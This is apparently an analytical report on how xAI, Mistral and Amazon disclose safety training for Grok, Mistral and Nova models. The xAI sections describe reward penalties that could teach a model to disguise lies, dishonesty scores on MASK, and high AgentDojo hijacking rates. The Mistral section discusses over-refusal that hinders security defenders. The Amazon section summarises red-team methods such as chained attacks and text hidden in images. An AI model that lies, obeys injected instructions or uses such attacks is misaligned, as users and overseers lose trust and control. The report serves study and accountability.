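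For "certain domains", xAI also used techniques similar to OpenAI's safe completions, which Yuan and colleagues described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Conventional refusal training has the model judge the request and then either comply in full or decline. This works poorly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how a certain type of computer virus spreads. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, and the reward is their product:

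r = h × s

Suppose three answers to the virus question receive these invented scores. Working attack code is fully helpful but unsafe (h = 1, s = 0), so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless (h = 0.2, s = 1) and gets 0.2. A general explanation with advice on protecting a network (h = 0.7, s = 1) gets 0.7, the highest reward, so the model learns to help as far as it safely can.

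xAI's refusal policy depends on what the user intends, while safe completions depend on what the answer contains. The two can diverge. A polite question with no sign of bad intent passes the first test, but a full answer to it might fail the second. Grok 4.20 apparently follows one principle in some domains and the other elsewhere, and xAI doesn't name the domains. Biology and chemistry are obvious candidates, since dangerous questions in those fields often look innocent.

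The safety data was a mix of synthetic and "production" data, which presumably means data from people's use of Grok. xAI also had the model generate adversarial attacks. The Grok 4.1 card described the training of xAI's input filters in nearly the same way. Either xAI later extended the practice to the main model, or it was already doing this and had not mentioned it.

xAI also describes training on behavior other than refusals. A language model judged how severe any undesirable behavior in a rollout was, and xAI lowered the reward accordingly. Suppose Grok solves a programming task and would earn a reward of 1, but falsely claims to have tested its code. The penalty might reduce the reward to 0.4. xAI applied penalties in environments designed to provoke a particular behavior, and also applied a general penalty across several ordinary environments. The general penalty could catch undesirable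 behavior that no environment was designed to provoke.

How well this works depends on details the card omits. xAI says it measures deception, sabotage, sycophancy and overconfidence, but it does not say which behaviors it penalized or how often the judge was right. If the judge misses well-disguised lies, the penalty may teach a model to disguise its lies. The danger would be greater if the judge also read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI avoided in deliberative alignment. xAI does not say whether its judge did.

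The card still reaches level 3 despite these gaps because it describes both the procedure and the kinds of data. It reports no measurement of any single step's effect. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test its refusals and look for deceptive behavior, but the card includes none of their findings. xAI assessed dangerous capabilities under a newer framework, which xAI (2025) had written for California law.

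### Grok 4.5 and later: one sentence

In July 2026, xAI changed the purpose of its cards. The stated primary purpose of the Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities so that readers know where it is most useful. Benchmarks for coding, engineering and office work come first. xAI describes safety training in one sentence, in a section on harmful output. There it lists SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based grading as methods for training the model to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes. The sentence meets level 2 because it ties named methods to a safety aim, but xAI had listed the same methods for Grok 4 a year earlier.

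The card omits the steps described for Grok 4.20, including reasoning about a policy, safe completions and penalties for bad behavior. xAI may have dropped these methods or just stopped describing them. For honesty, xAI again points to the system prompt, which it says steers the model toward honesty and "maximal truth-seeking".

A month later, the Grok 4.6 card repeated the sentence on safety training unchanged but gave a longer account of capability training. xAI says that Grok 4.5 models generated SFT examples in science, software and office work, and that automated checks removed problematic ones. It also lists what the reinforcement learning covered, including computer-aided design and optimizing low-level code for AI chips. xAI was evidently willing to publish this kind of detail about post-training, but did not do so for safety.

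xAI's announcement of Grok 4.7 in September 2026 follows the same pattern. In *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company adds to the news of longer reinforcement learning that the model has a larger base, and it promises its "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Good calibration presumably means refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. That could come from training, from filters or from the system prompt, and the phrase does not distinguish between them.

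### Comparing the scores

The table shows results from tests that xAI used in several model cards. AgentHarm measures how often a model with access to software tools complies with requests to carry out plainly malicious tasks, such as fraud. AgentDojo measures how often malicious instructions divert a model from its assigned task. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Model | MASK dishonesty | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | System prompt in the tests |
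|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 14% | 2% | Refusal policy and honesty instruction |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% | Reminder of the safety policy |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 47% | 8% | 0% | Refusal policy, apparently no honesty instruction |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 63% | 10% | 3% | Same |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 49% | 14% | 5% | Production prompt |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 46% | 4% | 1% | Production prompt |
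| Grok 4.20 | 27% (modified test) | 30% | 33% | Not specified |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% (regraded test) | Not reported | Not reported | Not specified for MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% (regraded test) | Not reported | Not reported | Not specified for MASK |

On MASK, the rate fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20, and xAI calls the newer model "significantly more honest". But it tested Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK and does not explain the changes. Its figure for Grok 4 is the same 43% it published in August 2025 from the original test. xAI may have rerun Grok 4 on the modified test and got the same result, or it may have compared scores from two different tests. It tentatively attributes the improvement to better instruction-following and does not credit its new penalties. The experiment with Grok 4 Fast is also a reason for caution, because three sentences in a system prompt changed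 that model's score by 26 points, more than the 16-point gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20.

Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4 on the other two tests. It complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, about twice Grok 4's rate, and hijacking attempts in AgentDojo succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. Readers could easily miss this because the table with these results has no column for earlier models, although the table on honesty does. xAI also repeats a sentence from the Grok 4.1 card saying that safety training can "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system", although the success rate of AgentDojo attacks rose from 5% or less in that card to 33% in this one.

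These results do not establish that safety training had become weaker. Grok 4's low scores came from tests with the refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt, and the Grok 4.20 card does not mention such a prompt in its section on misuse. If xAI tested the newer model without one, part of the rise would come from the missing instructions. Such a prompt does not stop every attack, though, since 26.9% of attacks on Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded even with the policy reminder.

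The Grok 4.20 card also reports an audit of three generations of Grok, using an automated tool that built detailed scenarios to pressure the models into particular kinds of misconduct. In ordinary chats, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of cases, compared with 19% for Grok 4 and 33% for Grok 4.1. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 had the highest rate of the three, at 32%, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI describes this as a side effect of the model's better obedience to system prompts, which it thinks may also explain the gain on MASK. A model that follows instructions more closely is more likely to obey an instruction to be honest, but also an instruction to do harm. Training in the instruction hierarchy should prevent the harmful obedience by putting the safety policy above a customer's instructions, but xAI does not mention the hierarchy in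 this card.

The refusal test provides somewhat better evidence that the new training worked. The answer rate on harmful requests in six languages fell from 7% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning to zero for Grok 4.20, and xAI describes the test in almost the same words in both cards. The training steps in the Grok 4.20 card directly target this behavior. But these are two different models, and xAI did not test a version of Grok 4.20 trained without those steps.

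For Grok 4.5, xAI changed the MASK test again. A response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The change addresses a fair objection, since a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant may not be asserting anything about mammoths on its own behalf. But it also excludes many of the answers that the original test was designed to detect. Grok 4.5's rate of 0.67% therefore can't be compared with Grok 4.20's 27% or with the 50% limit in the 2025 framework. xAI adds that it now tracks the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", whereas the framework used MASK to set a limit.

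Only Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 can be compared directly on the regraded test, and Grok 4.6 did worse. In the revised card, xAI reports a rate of 1.90% for Grok 4.6, almost three times the rate for Grok 4.5, but does not comment on the increase. If the test still has about 1,000 questions, the difference is roughly a dozen answers.

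## What does Mistral publish about safety training?

Mistral explains parts of its post-training in far more detail than xAI does, including the size of individual rewards. But its papers on Mistral 7B, Magistral and Ministral 3, from 2023 to 2026, contain nothing about training a model to refuse harmful requests or to be honest. When the company writes about safety, it mostly discusses system prompts, separate classifiers and test results. In October 2026 it promised to describe the post-training of its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, but it does not appear to have published that description yet.

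### Mistral 7B and its optional safety prompt

Mistral's first model had a base version and a chat version. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues made the chat version by fine-tuning the base model on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data (*Mistral 7B*, 2023). They used no proprietary data and called the result a "simple and preliminary demonstration" that the base model is easy to adapt. The paper does not name the datasets, some of which may have contained refusals. It is at level 1 of the disclosure scale.

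The guardrails came from a system prompt that deployers could choose to add. Its four sentences include instructions to be truthful and to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests that Jiang and colleagues sent it. They do not report how many it declined without the prompt, so readers can't tell whether the fine-tuning had taught it to refuse anything.

The researchers also measured how much the prompt reduced usefulness. On MT-Bench, which grades chat answers on a scale of 1 to 10, the score fell from 6.84 to 6.58 with Mistral's prompt, and to 6.38 with the prompt Meta wrote for its Llama 2 models. They also asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Mistral's model explained the command. A Llama 2 chat model with its own system prompt refused on ethical grounds, but answered correctly once the researchers removed the prompt.

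The same paper shows how to use the model as a filter. Given a special prompt, the model classifies a message, or its own answer, as acceptable or as containing illegal content, hateful content or unqualified advice. On a balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, its precision was 99.4% and its recall 95.6%, counting acceptable prompts as the positives. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the filter would have passed 956 of the ordinary ones and about 6 of the adversarial ones. Like the safety prompt, the filter is optional.

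### Magistral's rewards

Mistral published a much more detailed paper with its first reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mistral trained the larger model, Magistral Medium, by applying reinforcement learning to the existing Mistral Medium 3. For each math or coding problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program scored them as follows.

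| What the program checked | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer has the required format | 0.1; otherwise the total is 0 and grading stops |
| The final answer is correct, or the code passes all the tests | 0.9 |
| The problem, reasoning and answer are in the same language | 0.1 |
| The answer is close to the length limit or over it | A penalty of up to 0.1 |

Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above their group's average. For example, if the model writes four answers of acceptable length, all in the right format and language, and only one is correct, that answer scores 1.1 and the others score 0.2 each, for an average of 0.425. The correct answer is 0.675 above the average and the others are 0.225 below it, so the model shifts toward the correct one.

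None of these rewards concerns harm. The researchers used only problems with answers that a program could verify, and they describe in detail how they cut about 699,000 math problems to 38,000 and added 35,000 coding problems. A request for a fake bank email has no correct answer that a program could verify, so it would not have been in the data.

The researchers also dropped the penalty that normally keeps a model near its starting point. They found that the model drifted far from that point even with the penalty, which took extra computing. Without it, nothing in the method specifically preserved any refusals Mistral Medium 3 had learned.

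Rastogi and colleagues checked whether reasoning training had harmed the model's other abilities. The score for using software tools went from 87.2 to 87.4, and the score for following instructions from 86.8 to 87.4. The model also kept or improved most of its ability to interpret images, although this training used only text. These comparisons isolate the effect of the reasoning training because they use the same model before and after it. The paper has no test that runs harmful requests through both versions, which would have shown whether the training weakened refusals, so it stays at level 1.

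### Ministral 3's recipe

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete training recipe of the three. Mistral made this family of small models by distillation, which trains a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. The chat versions then went through SFT, again with a teacher, followed by an online form of DPO. The reasoning versions went through SFT on worked-out reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then the same online DPO.

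Ordinary DPO uses a fixed collection of better and worse answers. In the online form, the model writes two new answers to each prompt during training, and a reward model estimates which one people would prefer. If it estimates an 80% chance that people would prefer a refusal to the bank email, training favors the refusal with a weight of 0.8 and the email with a weight of 0.2. The outcome therefore depends on how the reward model learned to rank answers. Liu and colleagues describe its training data as pairs of answers but do not say who judged the pairs or by what standard.

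The paper describes a fixed rule that an answer stuck in an endless loop automatically loses, but it mentions no similar rule for harmful answers. Its account of reinforcement learning also doesn't say how harmful answers were treated. For open-ended prompts, a second model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share it met. The paper gives two examples of criteria, faithfulness to the prompt and the quality of the response. If those were the only criteria, a well-written scam email could score highly when the prompt asked for one.

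Ministral 3 may still have learned to refuse from its teachers. A student that imitates a model with safety training can pick up its refusals if the training data includes requests that trigger them. Mistral used Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher in pretraining and Mistral Medium 3 in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Liu and colleagues found that a teacher trained on human preferences produced better students than one with only SFT, but they measured this on general benchmarks. Their tests of the finished models cover knowledge, math, coding, images and chat quality, but not safety.

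Technical papers from other developers can be much more informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reaches level 3 disclosure, breaks down the safety examples used in SFT and gives a scoring rule for safety in reinforcement learning. Safety tasks, which included long conversations, jailbreaks and work with software tools, made up 5% of the training mix for one of the teacher models. The developers also report that during reinforcement learning, the model generally got better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones, and that a later stage of training reversed this pattern.

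### Larger models and thinner documents

Mistral says less about the training of its larger models. In *Introducing Mistral 3*, the announcement of Mistral Large 3 and the Ministral 3 family, Mistral (2025) writes that Large 3 matched the best open chat models "after post-training", but does not name any of the steps in that training.

It also refers customers to Mistral's AI Governance Hub for technical documentation. The hub lists the release date and status of each version of Large 3 and links to a zip archive of documentation. The page does not describe the archive's contents, which may include an account of safety training. The announcement is at level 0, but that rating does not cover the archive.

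Mistral's *Changelog* entry for Mistral Medium 3.5, an open-weight model from April 2026, gives the license, the intended uses and a setting for how long the model reasons, but mentions no training method. The changelog also refers readers to a "model card" for Mistral Large 4. At the time of the October preview, this card listed the model's size, price, context length and features. It included nothing about training or safety, so "model card" in Mistral's documentation can mean little more than a product page.

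### Mistral Large 4's built-in guardrails

Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and said in the announcement that it would share its "post-training methodology" as it worked toward releasing the weights. It released the weights on October 29 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). It is unclear whether Mistral has published the methodology somewhere inconspicuous or is still working on it. The omission is clearer in the Ministral 3 paper, which describes every stage of post-training without mentioning safety.

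During the preview, Mistral had cybersecurity companies, selected partners and government authorities red-team the model. They used "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". If it was the same model, at least some of the limits on ordinary users came from moderation outside the weights and would not carry over to the downloadable version.

When Mistral released Large 4's weights, it said the model's "built-in guardrails" could distinguish defensive hacking requests from malicious ones. Mistral measured refusals on the hacking-related prompts in three public tests: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, which xAI also used for several Grok models. Large 4 refused 96.6% of these prompts on average, the highest rate Mistral found among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

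"Built-in" suggests that the refusals come from the weights, but Mistral does not explain in the announcement how it trained the model to make this distinction, or say whether the tests used a system prompt. Mistral showed with its first model that a few sentences in a prompt can be enough for a perfect score on a set of harmful requests.

The preview version had refused 95%, slightly fewer than the final version. Between the two, Mistral did three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which Stanciuc reports was guided by customer feedback. Two versions of one model are easier to compare than two separate models, but the comparison still can't isolate the effect of safety training. Mistral credits the extra training with gains in coding and cyber defense, and does not say whether it included any harmful requests. The gain in refusals is also small enough that a change in the test setup could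 explain it.

Large 4's score on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can reproduce and patch real software flaws, apparently fell from 82% to 79% over the same period. A model that refuses more malicious requests may also refuse a few legitimate ones, which could explain both changes. However, Mistral says the final version handles defensive work "without unnecessary refusals". Its announcements for Large 4 mention reinforcement learning but do not connect it to safety, so they reach level 1.

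### Safety tools for customers

Mistral has long preferred to place safeguards around its models. When it launched a moderation service in November 2024, Mistral (2024) wrote that "system level guardrails are critical to protecting downstream deployments". The service is a classifier that sorts text into nine categories, and Mistral also used it in its own chatbot, Le Chat. In March 2026, Mistral released a new version and let customers set guardrails for a particular agent or a single request. According to Mistral's documentation, the new version has updated categories for dangerous content, crime and jailbreaking.

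Another classifier, Shieldstral, has no fixed categories. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small open-weight model that judges text or images against a policy written in plain language. Without retraining the model, a bank could forbid any message that imitates a bank, while a company that teaches employees to spot scams could allow such messages in its exercises. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the model answers yes or no when asked whether the content violates the policy, and the strength of that answer becomes a score. Customers have to run Shieldstral themselves because Mistral does not offer it as a service.

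On its download page for Shieldstral 1.0 3B, a classifier that serves as a filter, Mistral refers readers to a technical report. That report covers the classifier, not the training of Large 4.

### Can open weights replace documentation?

Mistral's strongest defense is that it releases the model itself. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Cybersecurity is Mistral's main example. Defenders often have to reproduce an attack to prove that a flaw is real, and Mistral points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on a test of this because they refused the task. A refusal during a security incident can itself cause harm. An organization that runs Large 4 on its own computers can set its own policy, and no provider can cut off its access.

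Open weights also make a developer's safety claims easier to check. A researcher can choose the system prompt, leave out every filter and repeat the same test a year later on exactly the same model. That was impossible with Grok 4, whose safeguards changed within weeks of xAI publishing the model's card. If Mistral reports a 96.6% refusal rate, outsiders with enough hardware can run the same prompts on the released weights. This access is often more useful than a developer's description for finding out what a model does.

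It is much less useful for learning how the model came to behave that way. A refusal looks the same whether the model learned it from written examples, from a teacher model or as a by-product of general post-training, and the weights contain no record of the training examples.

Knowing the cause helps predict how a model will behave in untested situations. Mistral says that Large 4's training data covered more than 160 languages, and few customers could test every kind of harmful request in all of them. If Mistral disclosed which languages its safety data covered, customers would know which ones to test first.

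Mistral publishes both base and chat versions of some models, including Large 3 and Ministral 3, so anyone can send both versions the same harmful requests and compare the answers. However, the difference reflects all of post-training, including the parts that teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A level 4 measurement would need a copy of the model trained without the safety data, which only Mistral could easily make.

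The base version of Ministral 3 may be a poor baseline for measuring the effect of safety training. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining worked better when the teacher was a chat or reasoning model instead of a base model. If they used such a teacher for the released models, the base versions could have learned some of its refusals before post-training began. Comparing the base and post-trained versions would then underestimate the total effect of safety training, including the teacher's.

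Customers are also free to retrain Large 4, but further training can weaken a model's refusals, even when a company only wants to teach it a product catalog. One common precaution is to mix some of the original data into the new training. Mistral did this with the smaller Magistral model, where 10% of the SFT examples were general instructions meant to preserve its other abilities. To preserve Large 4's refusals this way, a customer would need Mistral's safety data or a description good enough to write a substitute.

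Cost limits who can do any of this. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, and Stanciuc reports that even the compressed version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Universities and small companies may be able to rent that hardware for tests, but retraining takes considerably more hardware. Mistral also hasn't opened every model. When it introduced Magistral, it released only the small version's weights, so outsiders could not inspect those of Magistral Medium.

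Customers who want to set their own rules also need to know which rules the model has already been trained to follow. A hospital might write a policy that allows detailed questions about drug overdoses, then find that the model refuses them anyway. The hospital could find such conflicts one at a time by testing, but if Mistral published a refusal policy and explained how it trained the model to follow it, the hospital could anticipate many of them before choosing the model.

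## What do Amazon's Nova reports say about safety training?

Amazon's fullest account of safety training is in its first Nova report, from December 2024, where one paragraph links supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to safety. The Nova Premier report, published about five months later, has one general sentence on the subject. The main text of the Nova 2 report, from December 2025, names no safety training method. All three reports contain much more about testing than about safety training.

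### The training paragraph in the first report

In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, its report on the first Nova models, Amazon (2025) divides what it calls responsible AI into eight areas. The company turned these into more detailed design objectives, which the report does not list. Amazon names SFT and RLHF as ways of meeting the objectives for five of the areas.

| Area | Amazon's definition, shortened | SFT and RLHF named? |
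|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harmful output and misuse | Yes |
| Fairness | Considering effects on different groups | Yes |
| Veracity and robustness | Correct output, even for unexpected or hostile input | Yes |
| Controllability | Ways to monitor and steer the system | Yes |
| Privacy and security | Proper use and protection of data and models | Yes |
| Explainability | Understanding and evaluating output | No |
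| Governance | Good practice across the AI supply chain | No |
| Transparency | Letting people make informed choices about using AI | No |

The Nova reports do not list honesty as a separate area. The closest area is veracity, which concerns whether an answer is correct. A model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong without lying, and training it on better facts would not necessarily stop it from lying to customers when a business wants it to.

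Nova's safety training began with curated pretraining data. For supervised fine-tuning, Amazon created single-turn and multi-turn demonstrations in several languages. In a multi-turn conversation, the user might start with a harmless question about how banks word their notices and ask for a fake bank email only at the end. Amazon ran "helpfulness/harmfulness studies" to decide how much of each kind of data to use. Too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests.

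Amazon then collected human preferences between answers for RLHF and supplied a separate reward model just for responsible AI. In the report's introduction, it names two methods of learning from preferences, direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model. DPO does not need a reward model, so the responsible AI one probably scored answers during PPO, although Amazon could also have used it to pick the better and worse answers for DPO.

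When an evaluation or red-teaming exercise exposed a weakness, Amazon collected "semantically similar examples" for later rounds of SFT and RLHF. For example, if testers obtained the fake bank email by asking for it one sentence at a time, the next round might include requests for fake tax letters and parcel notices made the same way.

This is a sensible way to repair known weaknesses, but it can inflate test scores if the new training examples resemble the test prompts too closely. *Chatterbox Amazon Nova*, a poster with an Amazon researcher as corresponding author, describes keeping an outside set of safety tests separate from training to guard against this. The Nova models also improved on separate internal tests, which suggests that they learned more than the answers to particular prompts. According to the poster, acting on the outside results explains only part of the improvement.

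The paragraph reaches level 2 of the disclosure scale and has some of the detail of level 3, especially the separate reward model and the use of failed tests. Amazon never describes what the demonstrations taught the model to do, though they presumably included refusals. By contrast, xAI wrote in its card for Grok 4.20 that its examples showed the model reasoning about a refusal policy.

### Missing numbers and rules

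Amazon does not say how many demonstrations or preference judgments it used, or what share of the training data they made up. The same report is far more exact about hardware, giving an average of 6.5 minutes to restart training after an interruption on one type of chip, and 205 milliseconds to prepare the data loader each time.

Amazon also does not publish a refusal policy, so readers can't tell which requests the model should decline or how it should treat borderline ones. It does not say which languages the safety demonstrations were in, either. The pretraining data covered more than 200 languages, with an emphasis on 15. If the demonstrations covered only those 15, a customer working in Swahili would have more reason to run their own tests than one working in Spanish.

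The design of the reward matters just as much. Amazon does not explain how it combined the responsible-AI reward model with any general measure of quality. Suppose it added the two scores, multiplying the safety score by a weight w:

total = quality + w × safety

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scam email scores 2 for quality and −3 for safety, and a refusal with advice on spotting scams scores 0.5 and 1. The total reward is the quality score plus w times the safety score. If w is 0.25, the email gets 1.25 and the refusal 0.75, so training favors the email. Training favors the refusal once w exceeds 0.375. If w is 1, for example, the email gets −1 and the refusal 1.5. Two developers could use the same data and reward models but different values of w, and end up with models that behave in opposite ways. This is why readers can learn so little from the phrase "RAI-specific reward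 model" (RAI stands for responsible AI).

The report includes no measurements of what any training step achieved. Amazon probably has some, because a study of how different data mixes affect helpfulness and harmfulness would normally involve training several versions of a model and comparing them. If one of those mixes contained no safety demonstrations, publishing the comparison would bring the report to level 4.

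It is also unclear how much of the safety data came from people. In its answers in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon says that it crawls the web, licenses data and generates more with models, and that "humans do not create new data". This seems to conflict with the human preference data in the first Nova report, because the question's instructions list human preference annotations as an example of what developers should count. Amazon may not count a person's choice between two answers as new data, or it may have been describing a model trained differently.

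Amazon's other accounts don't resolve this. The blog post *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* calls the company's methods during training "automated", a word missing from the matching sentence in the report. Amazon's *Building trust into AI* divides the work into pretraining, post-training, evaluation and the assessment of extreme risks, and lists techniques that include RLHF and "model-breaking datasets". Its opening summary, written by a Nova model, mentions more than 70 tools for responsible AI and more than 500 research papers. These figures measure the company's overall effort and don't show how much safety data went into a Nova model.

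### How the account shrank

Amazon published *Amazon Nova Premier* on April 30, 2025, as an addendum to the first report. Amazon (2025) writes that its approach to responsible AI was "similar" to the earlier one and again had eight areas, with details updated on the advice of experts. In one sentence, it says it applied its requirements during data collection, pretraining and post-training, and in the filters used at run time. Amazon thus connects safety with post-training but names no method, so the report reaches level 1 at most.

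Premier was Amazon's most capable model at the time, and customers could distill it into customized versions of the smaller Pro, Lite and Micro models. As with Ministral 3, these models might pick up some of their teacher's refusals. Premier's safety training could therefore have affected the models customers built, which would have been a good reason to describe it in more detail than the smaller models' safety training.

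The Nova 2 report keeps most of this wording but drops the sentence about stages. In the main text, Amazon again calls its approach similar to that of previous launches, refers readers to the first report and says, in almost the same words, that it updated the details on the advice of experts, before moving on to dangerous capabilities. Amazon later says that the results of automated tests "directly informed model refinements", but a refinement could be new training data, a new filter or a new system prompt. By itself, the main text is at level 0.

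Nova 2 introduced models that can reason at length before answering, and a description from 2024 can't cover how Amazon trained that reasoning. It leaves open whether the models learned to think through a safety policy, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and whether the graders read the reasoning or only the final answer. Nova 2 also included a model that generates both text and images and one that converses by voice. Teaching a model not to draw something may well require different examples from teaching it not to write something.

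### Filters and the answers to the OECD

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, dated November 4, 2025, fills part of the gap in the Premier report. It contains Amazon's answers to a voluntary questionnaire based on a G7 code of conduct. The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes developers' answers. Amazon's answers cover Premier, Micro, Lite and Pro. Amazon writes that it adjusts the weights of Nova models through SFT and RLHF to bring them closer to its design goals, which include safety. This disclosure reaches level 2 and came six months after Amazon omitted both methods from Premier's own report. The passage is easy to miss because it appears in an answer about data quality and harmful bias.

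In the same answer, Amazon says its two main "control levers" over how a model behaves are the training data and the filters. It says a filter first checks the prompt, and the service may then add material, for example from a customer's own documents. The model then writes an answer, which a second filter checks before the user sees it.

Amazon had called these filters "a first and last line of defense" in 2024. The first looks for malicious or illegal requests and for attempts to get around the model's training, and the second checks whether the answer meets the company's objectives. Amazon says it uses them to react quickly to new threats and to gaps in the model's training, since it can update a filter without retraining the model.

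Neither document gives a refusal rate with and without the filters, so it is harder to say how much they contribute. For example, a service that lets through 1% of harmful requests might have a model that answers 2% of them and filters that miss half of those answers. Another service with the same 1% rate might have a model that answers 50% and filters that miss one in 50 of those answers. The two would look equally safe to a customer, but the model's training would account for most of the protection only in the first.

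### More than 300 ways to attack

Amazon describes its testing in much more detail. It tested the first Nova models using benchmarks for requests with an obvious harmful purpose and red teaming for requests that hide it. Amazon says its own analysts and experts developed more than 300 attack techniques by changing a prompt's wording, structure or medium. One technique was to place harmful text inside an innocent-looking picture. The team judged each change by how well it worked and how new it was, and chained techniques together.

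Three hundred techniques make almost 45,000 possible pairs, so the thoroughness of the testing depended on which combinations the team tried. Amazon does not report which ones it tried or how often the attacks succeeded. The count of 300 is evidence of the testers' effort, but it does not measure how well the model resisted the attacks.

A program called FLIRT automated part of the work. It starts with prompts people identified as likely to break a rule. A language model writes new prompts in the same style, the program sends them to Nova, and the ones that draw a prohibited answer become examples for the next round. Amazon also used FLIRT to look for false refusals, where Nova declines a harmless request.

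Four outside groups tested the first models as well.

| Tester | Subject | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence | Hate speech, political misinformation, extremism and attacks on the model's security | More than 9,700 prompts in 20 categories |
| Deloitte | Biological weapons | 30 questions, with follow-up on worrying answers |
| Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University | Dangerous chemicals | Sets of 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals, with 1,810 prompts about hazard labels |
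| Nemesys Insights | Radioactive and nuclear materials | 8 experts planning two scenarios in two teams over six hours |

Most of these tests concerned the models' knowledge. Deloitte, for example, rated answers on scientific accuracy and on how useful they would be to someone planning harm. A low rating could mean that the model had learned to withhold the information or had never had it.

For Premier, Amazon added another firm, Innodata, and extended some of the earlier tests. The Gomes Group checked whether alternative names for a chemical would get past the model's defenses. Nemesys considered attacks on nuclear facilities, including insider sabotage and an armed theft of plutonium. The Nova 2 report lists five more companies that checked the models' guardrails. Amazon says the models did well on its safety tests, but the only scores in the main text's safety section measure how well the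 models classify harmful content written by others.

Amazon says this task is "not directly related to model safety", but still treats the scores as a sign of alignment. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the Aegis test, Nova 2 Lite scored 85.84, up from 77.10 for the first Nova Lite, while Nova 2 Pro scored 81.39, down from 84.37 for the first Nova Pro. Even Nova 2 Lite's improvement is weak evidence about refusals, because a model may recognize a scam email and still write one.

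### Testing Premier for dangerous capabilities

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It sets thresholds for three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Amazon says it evaluates models during training and before release, and again before any major update that could make them substantially more capable. Some evaluations are uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a task with and without the model.

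The Premier report describes the evaluation for each danger and concludes that the model stayed below all three thresholds. For weapons, Amazon used three benchmarks of biological and other hazardous knowledge, along with red teaming and uplift studies by Nemesys. For cyberattacks, it used four benchmarks, and its own security staff ran the red teaming and uplift studies. For AI research, it used the RE-Bench benchmark and internal simulations, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the results. The report names all of these tests but gives no scores.

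In July, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), from Amazon's responsible-AI team, published *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, which they call the first comprehensive evaluation of the model's critical risks. They conclude that Premier was "safe for public release" under the commitments Amazon made in Paris. Amazon had already announced the same conclusion in the April report.

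This result reflects what Premier is able to do and shouldn't be read as evidence about safety training. In the OECD form, Amazon calls such evaluations "maximal capability assessments", meaning they are supposed to find the most a model can do. If Premier had refused to answer questions about pathogens, it would have scored low on a biology benchmark, and testers might have underestimated what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. A model with no safety training could stay below the thresholds if it wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

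METR considered this problem in its review of a later model, Nova 2 Lite, which appears in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). METR agreed that the model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. It based this conclusion mainly on records of the RE-Bench runs and scores on standard benchmarks, which Amazon provided. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out "severe under-elicitation", meaning that the tests had failed to bring out much of the model's ability. This makes the capability finding more credible, but METR did not assess how Amazon had trained the model to behave.

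The Nova 2 report is a little less definite about weapons than the Premier report, which presented Amazon's assessments as finished. For Nova 2, Amazon writes that its assessments were continuing and that "current evaluations" with Nemesys put the models below the threshold.

### Nova Forge and Ergo

In December 2025 Amazon also launched Nova Forge, a service for companies that want to build their own versions of Nova. Customers can start from a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and mix their own data with Amazon's. The checkpoint can come from pretraining, post-training or a stage in between called mid-training. Customers also get access to a responsible-AI toolkit.

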